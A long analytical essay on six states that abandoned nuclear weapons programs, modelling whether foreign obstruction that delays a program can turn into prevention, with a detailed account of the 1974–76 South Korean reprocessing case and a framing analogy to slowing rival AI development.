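# States that gave up nuclear weapons programs: when delay became prevention, and what this implies for slowing AI rivals

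## What a nuclear weapons program needs, and what it means to give one up

Nuclear reversal is a government's decision to stop a nuclear weapons program or to give up finished weapons. South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya each made such a decision between the mid-1970s and 2003. Their programs had little else in common, and some were not aimed at a bomb but could have led to one. Foreign governments, above all the United States, obstructed these programs by banning exports, getting suppliers to cancel contracts and threatening to withdraw aid or protection. Such measures slow a program but rarely make a bomb impossible, because a determined state can look for another supplier or learn to make the equipment itself. These cases raise the question of whether slowing a program can still determine if the state ever builds the weapon. Governments that try to slow a rival's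 development of artificial intelligence face much the same question.

In *Never Say Never Again* (2002–03), the Israeli security analyst Ariel Levite sought to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters feared in the 1960s had never appeared. Levite gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint, and called buying time the key component of a nonproliferation strategy. To judge that advice, we need to know which steps in a weapons program take the most time.

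### Two routes to a bomb

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium, according to official estimates cited in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026).

The uranium route starts with ore. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Engineers turn the refined ore into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it through machines that separate the two isotopes by their slight difference in weight. The best known is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only a little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands together. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235,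 while weapons need about 90 percent. Chemists then convert the gas into metal, and machinists shape it into a core. The simplest design, the gun-type bomb, fires one piece of uranium into another.

Reactors produce plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, operators behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. A plutonium bomb also needs a more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides at once.

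On either route, making the fissile material usually takes longest. Scientists can design the weapon and test its non-nuclear parts while the enrichment or reprocessing plant is being built, so the date of the first bomb depends mostly on the plant. The political scientist Scott Sagan reviews several estimates of the time required in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*. In 1977, a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that a state that already had fissile material could produce a weapon within one year. A state with a reactor but no way to extract the plutonium would need four years, so lacking a reprocessing plant added three years. A state starting from nothing would need at least six. The team put Taiwan and South Africa in the one-year group, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil in the four-year group, and Libya in the last group.

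A later study by Robert Harney and colleagues broke the uranium route into 196 tasks and estimated that a crash program would cut the time needed to build six weapons only from about six and a half years to five. Actual programs have been slower. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, found that states took on average 14 years to produce significant quantities of material with centrifuges and 10 years with reprocessing. Of 18 states that took an interest in centrifuges, 7 succeeded.

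Sagan distrusts all of these figures as forecasts. Wohlstetter's team and Harney's both worked from American experience, and Wohlstetter's assumed a united government and no outside interference. The laboratory's averages mix rich industrial states with poor ones and ignore export controls, which tightened over the decades and so affected latecomers most. In the six states, obstruction may explain some of the gap between an engineer's estimate and the actual program, but so may incompetence or a leader who never much wanted nuclear weapons.

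Outsiders also struggle to tell what a plant is for. The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and weapons material, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. Reprocessing has a civilian purpose too, since plutonium can serve as reactor fuel. Governments could therefore seek such plants openly, and suppliers could sell them with few qualms. In the mid-1970s West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with a reprocessing plant and an experimental enrichment facility as part of a civilian power deal. At the time, governments could present even a nuclear test as civilian. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term for blasts that were supposed to dig canals or help with mining, and Argentina and Brazil claimed the right to conduct such explosions themselves.

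### What the treaty forbids

The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, or define what it means to "manufacture" a weapon. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators knew this and left the gap on purpose, because many states would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an extreme emergency. A member may withdraw at ninety days' notice. Safeguards cover nuclear material, and no international body has a standing mandate to look for bomb design or missile work. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed outside the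 treaty until the 1990s. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya joined by the mid-1970s, and all three continued weapons-related work as members.

### Reversal, hedging and latency

Levite placed a strategy called hedging between pursuing a weapon and rolling a program back. A hedging state keeps the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without deciding to build one. Latency is the technical capacity itself, whether or not a state wants weapons. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat 2014), a report on a workshop in Washington, records that participants recognized that latency is not evidence of intention. Levite and Dalton use the word more narrowly, for capacity that builds up without a plan for a weapons option. The broader sense is more useful for comparing states because we can apply it without knowing what a government privately wanted.

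Levite and Dalton also give rough timelines for these positions. A latent state is more than two years from a weapon, and a hedging state is more than six months away. A state at what they call the nuclear threshold could have a first device three to six months after deciding to build it.

These distinctions can change how we judge a whole case. According to Levite and Dalton, Taiwanese officials said quite explicitly in the 1970s and 1980s that they wanted to reach the threshold. If so, the foreign pressure that stopped them removed their option of ordering a bomb at short notice, which is still important but different from stopping a bomb that someone had already ordered.

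Analysts often missed the difference. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that intelligence estimates, and many later studies, had seen an intention to build weapons in programs where little or none existed. That bias makes obstruction look more effective than it was, because a state that never wanted the bomb will appear in the records as one that was prevented from getting it.

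### When a program starts and when it stops

Brazil shows how arbitrary a program's start date can be. The political scientists Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date its program from 1953, when Brazilian officials secretly negotiated with German scientists for three centrifuges. The deal came to light and failed. Doyle (1999), in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, a report on a workshop of former officials from both countries and the United States, says Brazil launched a secret program in 1978, in parallel with its civilian one. Both works say Brazil turned away from the program around 1990, so it lasted either about 37 years or about 12. Any estimate of how long outsiders delayed Brazil depends on which start date is used.

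Monteiro and Debs date the start of Argentina's program to 1968 because the country then began extracting plutonium at a single pilot-scale plant, but they conclude that it was not trying to build weapons. A mid-2000s report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, nevertheless listed all six states among the countries that had abandoned nuclear weapons or weapons programs, along with Canada, Spain and Switzerland. Totals also vary slightly. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a program, but one published summary of the paper gives 17 as the number that launched one, and another gives 16.

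Capability should be easier to record than intention, but scholars have made mistakes there too. Sagan examined a widely used dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, which scored states on factors such as nitric acid production and car manufacturing and did not treat fissile material as essential. For 2001, it gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher score than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. It also rated South Africa as lacking the full capability to build nuclear weapons, although South Africa had built six and still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection.

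That stockpile shows why the word "abandoned" can mislead. A government can dismantle its bombs or cancel the project and still keep the material, the plants and the people. It can also start again later. Monteiro and Debs record two Australian programs, one ending in 1961 and the next beginning in 1967, after China had acquired the bomb. One participant at Pilat's workshop called the process of reversal "often uncertain, murky and ultimately reversible". Prevention therefore has to mean that the state gives up the program and does not resume it.

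### The six states

With those cautions, here is an outline of each case. The dates for Argentina, Brazil and Libya are the ones Monteiro and Debs use, and several of the others are approximate.

| State | Work began | Furthest point reached | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Early 1970s | Deal to buy a French reprocessing plant, never built | 1976 |
| Taiwan | Late 1960s | Research reactor and small-scale reprocessing work; no weapon | 1988, after an earlier halt in the 1970s |
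| Argentina | 1968 | Pilot reprocessing; an enrichment plant, secret until 1983 | 1990 |
| Brazil | 1953 (secret parallel program from 1978) | Laboratory-scale enrichment; two test shafts, never used | 1990 |
| South Africa | Early 1970s | Six completed devices | 1989–91 |
| Libya | 1970 | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the black market; no weapons-grade uranium | 2003 |

No single explanation fits all six cases. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, so by the time its government reversed course, it was too late to delay a first weapon. Libya stopped its program under Muammar Gaddafi, the same leader who had started it, so a change of government can't explain the decision.

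It is doubtful that Argentina or Brazil had a bomb project to give up. Doyle reports little evidence that either country ever made a concrete decision to build nuclear weapons. The Argentines and Brazilians at his workshop insisted that their programs had been entirely non-military, though they had an interest in saying so. Parts of the Brazilian military did want a nuclear explosive, and those shafts had been dug. But according to Monteiro and Debs, when the air force proposed a test explosion in 1984, the president, himself a general, refused.

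### Slowing a program and ending it

Accounts of these cases tend to combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that outsiders slowed the program, that the government ended it, and that the delay helped lead the government to end it.

To show that outsiders slowed a program, one has to estimate how fast it would have gone without them, allowing for delays caused by its own failings. In Libya those delays were large. An American commission in 2005, which Sagan quotes, called the country "an inept bungler". Obstruction can also give a country a reason to acquire more dangerous technology than it was denied. When American laws of 1977 and 1978 cut off supplies of enriched uranium fuel to countries outside the NPT, Argentina responded, according to Monteiro and Debs, by starting a secret enrichment program.

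A successful intervention also does not mean that the program will end. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Both pressed it to stop, and it did not carry out the test, but it went on to build the bombs in secret.

The hardest claim to establish is that outside efforts caused a program to end. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, studied American efforts to keep several countries, including South Korea, from making their own nuclear fuel. The efforts had mixed results, and Cleary found that underlying trends usually influenced a government's decision more than American diplomacy did. Foreign obstruction may also get credit for both the delay and the end of a program when the cause was a leader who was losing interest, let the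 schedule slip and later canceled the work.

A case would count in favor of delay if a change, such as a new leader, a security guarantee or a settlement with a neighbor, came before the weapon was finished but would have come too late had the program run on time. In such a case, the delay decided the outcome if the government would have kept a finished bomb, but made little difference if it would have given the bomb up, as South Africa did.

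## Why a delay might end in abandonment: the theoretical arguments

The longer a program takes, the more time there is for a new leader, a settlement with a neighbor or a change of mind to stop it. How much a delay helps depends on how willing the government is to stop in any given year. A simple model expresses this relationship exactly, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any of the six states.

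### A constant chance of giving up

Take a program that needs T more years to produce its first weapon, and suppose that its government abandons it at a constant yearly rate a. If a is 0.05, about five of every hundred such programs still running in January will have stopped by December. The chance that a program survives for T years is e^(−aT), where e is roughly 2.718. (Physicists use the same formula for radioactive decay.) The chance that the government gives up before it has a weapon is therefore

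1 − e^(−aT)

Now suppose foreign obstruction adds d years to the schedule. The government has T + d years in which it might give up, and its chance of doing so rises by

e^(−aT) × (1 − e^(−ad))

The left-hand term is the chance that the government is still working on the program on the date it would have finished without obstruction. The term in brackets is the chance that a government still working then gives up during the added years. Their product is the chance that the delay changes the outcome.

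If a is 0.05 and the government has five years of work left, it has a 22% chance of giving up before it has a bomb. A five-year delay raises that chance to 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the government gets its weapon five years late. If a is zero, the government always gets the weapon, so outsiders can only postpone it, though that may be worth the effort.

| Yearly abandonment rate | Chance of abandonment, 5 years left | Chance after a 5-year delay | Gain in percentage points |
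|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 17 |
| 14% | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 40% | 86% | 98% | 12 |

Delay does little to stop a determined government, which will carry on anyway. It also does less than one might hope against a half-hearted government, which would probably have quit without it. Delay helps most when the government has about an even chance of giving up before the original completion date.

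A delay also adds more to the chance of abandonment when the program is close to a bomb. At a 5% annual rate of abandonment, five added years raise that chance by 21 percentage points if the program was one year from a bomb, and by 13 if it was ten years away, because more governments would have quit anyway over ten years. But it is presumably easier to block the sale of a plant early on than to halt one that is already running.

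Assuming that every government abandons its program at the same rate may overstate the benefit of delay. Suppose instead that half of all governments abandon their programs at 10% a year and the other half never do. The average rate still starts at 5%, but the five-year delay now raises the overall chance of abandonment from 20% to 32%, a gain of 12 points instead of 17. No delay can raise it above 50%. Abandonments also become rarer as the wavering governments drop out, so an observer might conclude that long programs harden a government's resolve even though no government has changed.

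The model also counts a finished weapon as permanent, which South Africa's was not.

### Programs as a series of decisions

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that *a* stays fixed while outsiders interfere with the program. Sagan complains that scholars have long studied the supply of nuclear technology and the demand for nuclear weapons separately, and so have paid too little attention to how they affect each other. If obstruction changes how much a government wants the bomb, it changes *a* as well as the schedule.

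To say which way it changes, we need an account of how governments come to stop, and the political scientist Koch (2023) offers one in *Nuclear Decisions*. Koch argues that few of the roughly two dozen states that have decided to pursue the bomb raced for it, especially after the early Cold War. Leaders repeatedly decide to speed a program up or slow it down. They might speed it up by ordering a crash effort or by moving from research to building an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and slow it down by cutting its budget, suspending work on a test site or moving money to conventional weapons. Koch calls any significant decision to slow or suspend a program a "reversal", so many of Koch's reversals fall well short of abandonment.

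Koch had developed the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014), which called these choices "pace decisions" and distinguished a program's pace from its stage, meaning how far the work has got. Leaders usually make pace decisions in secret, and the results can take years to appear. Pakistan decided to speed up its program in 1975 and again in 1977, but did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1983. Explaining why a program ended therefore requires looking at conditions when the leader decided to end it, which may be very different from those when the work visibly stopped. The lag also makes it easy to credit an embargo with a slowdown that the leader had already ordered.

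In this theory, leaders are influenced from abroad by treaties, export rules and political pressure, which have changed over three periods since the 1940s, and at home by experts. Few leaders know much about nuclear science, so they rely on the national nuclear agency and the armed forces to tell them what a program is worth. Nuclear scientists have a professional interest in continuing the program, and because their work is secret and hard for others to check, they can shape what the leader hears about it. Military officers may prefer conventional arms, which they can use immediately and expect to need in the next war. Koch's statistical models support the claims about both scientists and officers.

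The theory is hard to test because it depends on what advisers told leaders in private and whether the leaders believed them, but it could explain an abandonment rate. If a country changes its leader every eight years on average, and two in five new leaders cancel the program, the rate is 5% a year, as in the example. But the chance of cancellation is concentrated at the handovers. A one-year delay could decide the outcome if it kept the program unfinished until a new leader took over, while a five-year delay that ended a month before the handover would only postpone the weapon.

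Koch's account also complicates the idea of an added delay, d. A leader who learns that a foreign supplier has pulled out can win back some of the lost time by ordering a crash program. Or the leader may have been in no hurry, and the embargo held up work that would have been slow anyway. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose argument Koch disputes, blames much of the slowness of nuclear programs on leaders who meddle in their scientists' work.

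### How delay could make a government more likely to stop

The discouragement of a long delay can end a program, as Koch's account of Japan during the Second World War shows. Army Minister Tōjō Hideki started the work in 1940, before the American effort, but most officials gave it low priority, and the army and navy ran separate projects. The scientists advised officers that a bomb would take too long to build. A frustrated navy captain who ran one project first told the scientists to redouble their efforts, then abandoned the project for research that was making better progress. The army minister shut down the army's program in June 1945, and the navy ended a second project in July.

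Japan is only a partial guide to what foreign obstruction can do, because lack of money, divided organization and the war itself caused much of the delay, and by then the country was close to defeat. The captain's first reaction was to push harder. Koch examined the secondary effects of supply-side controls on nuclear programs in an earlier article, *Frustration and Delay* (2019).

Cost, as well as frustration, can lead a government to abandon a delayed program. Quitting saves little when a bomb is six months away, but if obstruction keeps it five years away, the government can always save five years of spending by canceling the program. In Koch's theory, the armed forces have a reason to point this out, since the money could buy conventional weapons instead.

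The most common case for export controls relies on buying time for other policies to work, rather than on frustration or cost. Its supporters generally accept that controls can't stop a determined state, but argue that they delay it by making its program harder and more expensive. During the delay, an ally might offer a security guarantee or threaten to withdraw one, rival neighbors might negotiate, or diplomats might persuade the government to accept inspections. Levite had this kind of combination in mind when recommending that the United States buy time. On this argument, the added years don't change anyone's mind by themselves, so the abandonment rate stays the same if nobody uses them for diplomacy. Controls and diplomacy can therefore both be necessary to the result, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

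Bargaining has a better chance when the government is prepared to wait. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, observed that over five decades the few states able to make fissile material tended to delay building weapons or to forgo them. Volpe studied how such states use their nuclear technology as leverage in negotiations. A government can trade an unfinished program for aid, protection or recognition. But that gives it a reason to keep the program going until someone makes a good offer, so the prospect of a deal can prolong a program as well as end it.

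### How delay could make a government less likely to stop

The same years of obstruction can increase a government's commitment. Ministers who have spent heavily on a program may be unwilling to admit that they wasted the money. An open embargo also makes the program a matter of national pride. A leader who might have quietly dropped an overdue and expensive project will find that harder if the public would see it as giving in to a foreign power. The nuclear agency can also blame the embargo for delays that were its own fault, whereas Japan's scientists had no foreign supplier to blame.

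The most lasting effect of a supplier's refusal may be the domestic industry that the buyer builds instead. Koch classes a switch from trying to buy nuclear weapons abroad to trying to build them at home as a decision to accelerate, and a supplier's refusal can force that switch. The country then needs its own laboratories, factories and trained engineers, and an embargo has much less effect on equipment made at home. Argentina's secret enrichment program, begun after the United States cut off fuel supplies, is a possible example. The new institutions may also defend the program politically. Koch argues that nuclear agencies are better able to prevent a slowdown when they are more independent and have better access to the leader.

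*Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes many unintended consequences of attempts to withhold computing, space, defense and nuclear technology. In a 2014 paper reported by Nextgov, the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp argued that governments rely too heavily on restricting access to such technology.

Obstruction can also frighten the target state. *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics 2018), a set of briefing slides based on data from 1945 to 2012, concluded that the most common coercive tactics did more to risk proliferation than to encourage reversal, and that the message a policy sent about the target's security mattered most. A government that takes an export ban as a sign of hostility, perhaps of a coming attack, has more reason to want a deterrent. Koch points out that fear of attack can push a leader either to give up the program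 and so remove the cause of the threat, or to finish it sooner. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) objects to studies that sort such policies only into successes and failures, because they miss the cases in which pressure made matters worse.

The model can be used to estimate how large these effects would have to be to change the outcome. In the original example, a five-year delay raises the chance of abandonment from 22% to 39%. If frustration doubles the abandonment rate to 10% a year during the added years, the chance rises to 53%. If resentment instead halves the rate to 2.5% from the moment obstruction begins, the chance over ten years is 22%, the same as without the delay, so the bomb is postponed but abandonment is no more likely. At 1% a year, the chance falls to about 10%, and the government is more likely to end up with a bomb than if outsiders had left it alone, even though they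 delayed the program by the full five years.

These arguments do not show which effect is stronger, and the answer probably varies from case to case. Frustration seems most likely to outweigh resentment where the leader already had doubts, the armed forces want the money, and the obstruction is quiet enough that nobody has to defy it in public. Resentment is more likely to outweigh frustration where the program is a public symbol and the country has the industry to continue alone.

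### Programs that start again

Abandonment is prevention only if it lasts. Suppose governments that have given up a program restart it at a constant rate of 1% a year. After 30 years, 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, will have restarted at least once. In the original example, the share of programs that stop and have not restarted 30 years later is then 16% without the delay and 29% with it, so the delay adds 13 percentage points rather than the 17 it would add if no program restarted. At a restart rate of 5% a year, about 78% of abandoned programs would restart within 30 years.

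A low restart rate is hard to tell apart from zero. At 1% a year, about three in four reversals would last at least three decades, so a long quiet period doesn't prove that a government has lost interest for good.

Koch names Iran, North Korea, India, Taiwan, the former Yugoslavia and Pakistan as states that slowed or suspended a program and later sped it up or revived it. Brazil, Australia, Sweden, South Africa and Switzerland eventually ended theirs. The list can't be used to calculate a restart rate, because it includes programs that had only slowed down, but it does show that a pause is weak evidence that a program is over. Some leaders suspend work to win concessions from a foreign government and intend to resume when it suits them. Others do lose interest, but they or their successors can be persuaded to resume, as happened twice in India.

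A restart may also be quicker than the first attempt, because the scientists already know how to do the work and the plants may still be standing. In a statistical study of nuclear reversal, the political scientists Eleonora Mattiacci and Benjamin Jones found that states with more latency, meaning more of the capacity needed to build weapons, were more likely to start programs and to acquire weapons, but also more likely to reverse course. They argue that a state gives up less by stopping if it can restart easily. If they are right, the abandonment rate and the restart rate are connected, because the governments that are easiest to persuade to stop can also restart most easily.

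### Three tests of prevention

The model and the objections to it lead to three tests for deciding whether a delay became prevention.

**The political change must come before completion, during the years that the delay added.** A government that changed course earlier would have stopped in time anyway. Applying this test requires estimating when an unfinished program would have been completed, and engineers' estimates of such dates are poor. The test also does not establish why the change happened. A new president may come to power for reasons unconnected with the nuclear program, and the delay still matters if it left that president with an unfinished project to cancel.

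**The government makes its decision hard to undo.** It can dismantle plants, send fissile material abroad or accept inspectors, so that a successor who wanted to restart would need more time and face a greater risk of discovery. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that joining the NPT makes any later decision to seek weapons harder. Keeping a civilian nuclear industry preserves technical skill, but in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that it also makes outsiders more likely to detect a parallel weapons program.

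Making the decision to stop hard to reverse can delay it. Mattiacci and Jones also found that the nonproliferation regime, the system of treaties and inspections built around the NPT, discourages states from starting programs but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. That fits their argument about latency, that a leader who could not restart a program will be slower to stop it. Outsiders may therefore do better to accept a reversible halt first and ask for the dismantling later, though the state could restart its program in the meantime.

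**The motive does not return.** A government that stopped because an ally promised protection may reconsider if the promise weakens, as may one that stopped because it had made peace with a neighbor if the peace fails. Koch warns against attributing the motive to security alone. India's program slowed in the mid- to late 1970s despite nuclear progress in China and Pakistan, and Brazil gave up its program with little or no change in its security. Prestige, a nuclear agency's ambitions or one leader's beliefs can also sustain a program, and any of these motives can return.

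Obstructing a weapons program may not remove the motive behind it, and a motive is harder to observe than a dismantled plant. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from crossing the nuclear weapons threshold. Afterwards, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, policymakers were trying to judge whether Iran could rebuild its damaged program and whether it wanted to. Bombing a plant reduces a state's ability to build weapons for a time, but it may leave the desire unchanged or make it stronger.

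## Declassified diplomatic records: South Korea

Between 1974 and 1976 American and Canadian diplomats tried to stop South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, from buying a plant to extract plutonium. They reported each step to their capitals, and many of their cables are now public. American troops defended South Korea and American loans paid for its reactors, so Washington could go beyond slowing the program and threaten to withdraw protection that Park already had, a tactic scholars call alliance coercion.

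### Why Park wanted the option

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to bring home an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park objected strongly. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, cites the historian Se Young Jang's finding that this decision was a major catalyst for the weapons program. Park already doubted the Americans, who had reacted cautiously in January 1968 when North Korea sent commandos to raid the presidential residence and seized an American spy ship. In 1971 Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Park.

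The CIA reviewed Park's program in a June 1978 report that it released in 2005. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon 2011) summarizes the report and checks it against embassy cables. According to the CIA, Park alone decided in late 1974 to develop nuclear weapons technology, after a vague briefing. As of 1978, no official had written a study of the arguments for and against. One physicist, assisted by an explosives technician, had been working on a bomb design since 1972. After Park's decision, the Agency for Defense Development, part of the defense ministry, put about fifty people on a nuclear warhead under the code name Project 890. By mid-1976, more than 250 others were working on a missile.

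It is less clear whether Park had ordered a bomb. According to an American intelligence report of November 1974, which Burr reproduces, Park told Korean journalists that scientists were to build atomic bombs by 1977. The CIA concluded in 1978 that Park had wanted only the capacity to build them, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". If the CIA was right, the program was a hedge. But the hedge needed the same plant as a bomb would, so American officials could oppose the plant without determining what Park intended.

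### The French contract

South Korea could not legally reprocess American reactor fuel without American consent, and in January 1972 American opposition ended its first inquiries to companies in the United States and Japan. In May it turned to France, which had its own nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reconstructs the deal from Korean diplomatic files. The French atomic energy commission signed a memorandum with Seoul in October 1974, choosing a form that did not legally bind it. On 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with the French engineering company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a small reprocessing plant.

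Korean officials called the plant a training laboratory. In October 1975, their ambassador in Washington argued that it was too small to matter for weapons. The deputy secretary of state replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation. That is enough for two or three bombs. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

The plant also needed spent fuel. South Korea was negotiating with Canada for two kinds of reactor, both of which run on natural uranium and so need no American enriched fuel. One was the NRX, a research reactor of the type that had made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The other was the CANDU, a large power reactor that operators can refuel while it is running, which makes it harder for inspectors to notice missing fuel. After the Indian test, Canada ended the NRX talks at Washington's request but kept the CANDU on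 offer, with conditions.

### How three governments stopped the sale

The first condition was that South Korea ratify the NPT, which it did in the spring of 1975. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, finds that Canada's pressure was decisive and that Korean ministers had agreed to ratify by early March, before the United States pressed them seriously. Historians had usually credited American pressure. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) describes ratification, together with a revised nuclear agreement with Washington, as a decisive turning point. This overstates the treaty's effect, since South Korea signed the French contract that same spring and the warhead team was still recruiting. But membership did bring inspectors, and Park would have to break or leave the treaty to use the plutonium.

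Washington moved slowly. In March 1975 the State Department set out to discourage any Korean nuclear explosive or missile to deliver it, then spent months confirming its legal veto over American fuel and sounding out Canada and France. Secretary of State Kissinger hesitated over the summer. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, by White House staff members Lodal and Elliott, laid out a choice between pressing Seoul to cancel the reprocessing plant and relying on the treaty and its inspectors. In a cover note that Burr summarizes, they also pointed out that stopping the plant would leave South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb in place.

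The American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, made the first formal request to cancel the purchase in late August. On 4 September 1975 he cabled the State Department that senior South Korean officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told him about the request. Sneider had argued in the spring for a "direct, early, and firm" approach, but was now reluctant to force a confrontation and judged South Korea "a long way" from a nuclear capability. The officials resented being told to give up something Japan was buying on a larger scale. On 23 October the acting foreign minister told Sneider that canceling was impossible.

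In response to the refusal, Habib and Lord (1975) recommended stronger opposition in a memorandum to Kissinger dated 18 November, *Korean Reprocessing*. If Seoul went ahead, Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second American power reactor, and would warn that future cooperation on nuclear energy was at risk. In return for canceling, South Korea could have help making reactor fuel, training for its scientists, and a share in a multinational reprocessing plant elsewhere in East Asia. The plan excluded breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the security relationship.

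Habib and Lord thought the Koreans were partly bluffing and that Park's government expected the Americans to back down. Their fallback was a five-year moratorium on the plant, which would let Park retreat without losing face and give diplomats time to weaken Korean interest in a bomb. They estimated that the moratorium would probably delay a first weapon from the early 1980s to the mid-1980s. They also saw a risk that Park might agree to wait and then, when the five years were up, claim that the Americans had consented to his going ahead. Kissinger approved the stronger opposition on 2 December and left the moratorium for later.

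France's representative at the IAEA had told the Americans that reprocessing sales brought in little money, and that Paris would accept a Korean cancellation if the company recovered its costs. President Giscard d'Estaing did not want to cancel the sale himself, because nationalists in his own government favored nuclear exports. According to Choi and Lee, he asked President Ford to make the Koreans withdraw, and meanwhile withheld approval for construction. He was also seeking American help with French ballistic missiles. In mid-December a Korean nuclear official met the company's representative in Japan and learned that Giscard was holding up the project over doubts about its purpose.

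Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up once it understood that France would not deliver. Their evidence for the meeting is a letter in which the Korean official repeats what a salesman said about President Giscard. The letter is therefore better evidence of what Seoul believed than of what Giscard had decided, but Seoul's belief is what matters for explaining its decision.

The deadline came from Canada's reactor agreement with South Korea, which was due for signature on 26 January 1976. According to an embassy cable to the State Department, Canada's ambassador had warned in July 1975 that South Korea could lose the CANDU reactor over the French plant, and by January Ottawa was pressing much harder. On 14 January the deputy prime minister, Nam Duck-woo, told Sneider that the government had come a "long way" toward reversing itself but needed more than one round of talks. He feared that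 the president's office would react severely if Canada refused to sign, and said it would blame Washington. Sneider reported to the State Department that the Americans would hold no follow-up talks until Seoul had decided to cancel the plant.

South Korea dropped the French contract that month, and Canada signed on the 26th. Korean foreign ministry papers opened in 2008 describe the French purchase as "indefinitely" postponed, according to *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008, *Korea Times*). *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* (History News Network) reports that Kissinger and Canada's foreign minister agreed the allies had struck a "knockout blow". Korean and American officials met in February and June to discuss the promised cooperation, but Choi and Lee found no later talks to revise their nuclear agreement.

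### What continued

Project 890 continued for eleven months after the knockout blow, until Park suspended it in December 1976. The CIA attributed his decision only partly to American pressure. It judged that the South Korean weapons agency's poor performance had also strongly influenced him, along with the lack of any immediate need for a bomb. The warhead team "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence", and the weapons agency had exaggerated its abilities to win a bigger budget.

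By June 1978 the CIA could find no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon, trying to get enrichment or reprocessing technology, or stockpiling fissile material. But it did find related work. The warhead designers had moved to conventional high explosives, which require skills also needed for a plutonium bomb. In September 1977 the missile engineers had resumed converting an American anti-aircraft missile to hit ground targets, and they began test flights the following April. South Korea had also bought lasers of a kind that suggested early research on separating uranium isotopes. The CIA believed Korean leaders tolerated such work because it kept the nuclear option open without committing them to anything.

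In 1977 Park again faced the danger that had led him to start the program, an American withdrawal. On 26 January, within a week of taking office, President Carter ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and his administration intended to withdraw the ground troops as well. In May Korean officials began to speak publicly about acquiring nuclear weapons. The CIA thought the speeches were meant to reassure the Korean public and make Carter reconsider, and it saw no sign that the government was debating a new program. Carter had withdrawn only about 1,500 troops when he reversed the policy in 1979.

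A weaker American commitment revived the missile work and the talk of a bomb but, as far as the CIA could tell, did not revive the bomb project itself. Park may have expected Congress and the Pentagon to defeat the troop withdrawal, as they largely did. He also had no reprocessing plant, and Washington had cut off his access to foreign suppliers, so restarting the project would have meant building a plant at home.

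On 26 October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed Park. Many South Koreans came to believe that the CIA had arranged the killing to stop the nuclear program, but Hayes and Moon point out that the CIA's relaxed 1978 assessment does not fit that theory. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in a coup, had no stake in Park's project and something to gain by giving it up, because he badly needed recognition from the incoming Reagan administration. In 1981 he cut back and renamed the nuclear research institute and scrapped the remaining weapons and missile work.

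### A guarantee, or the threat of losing one?

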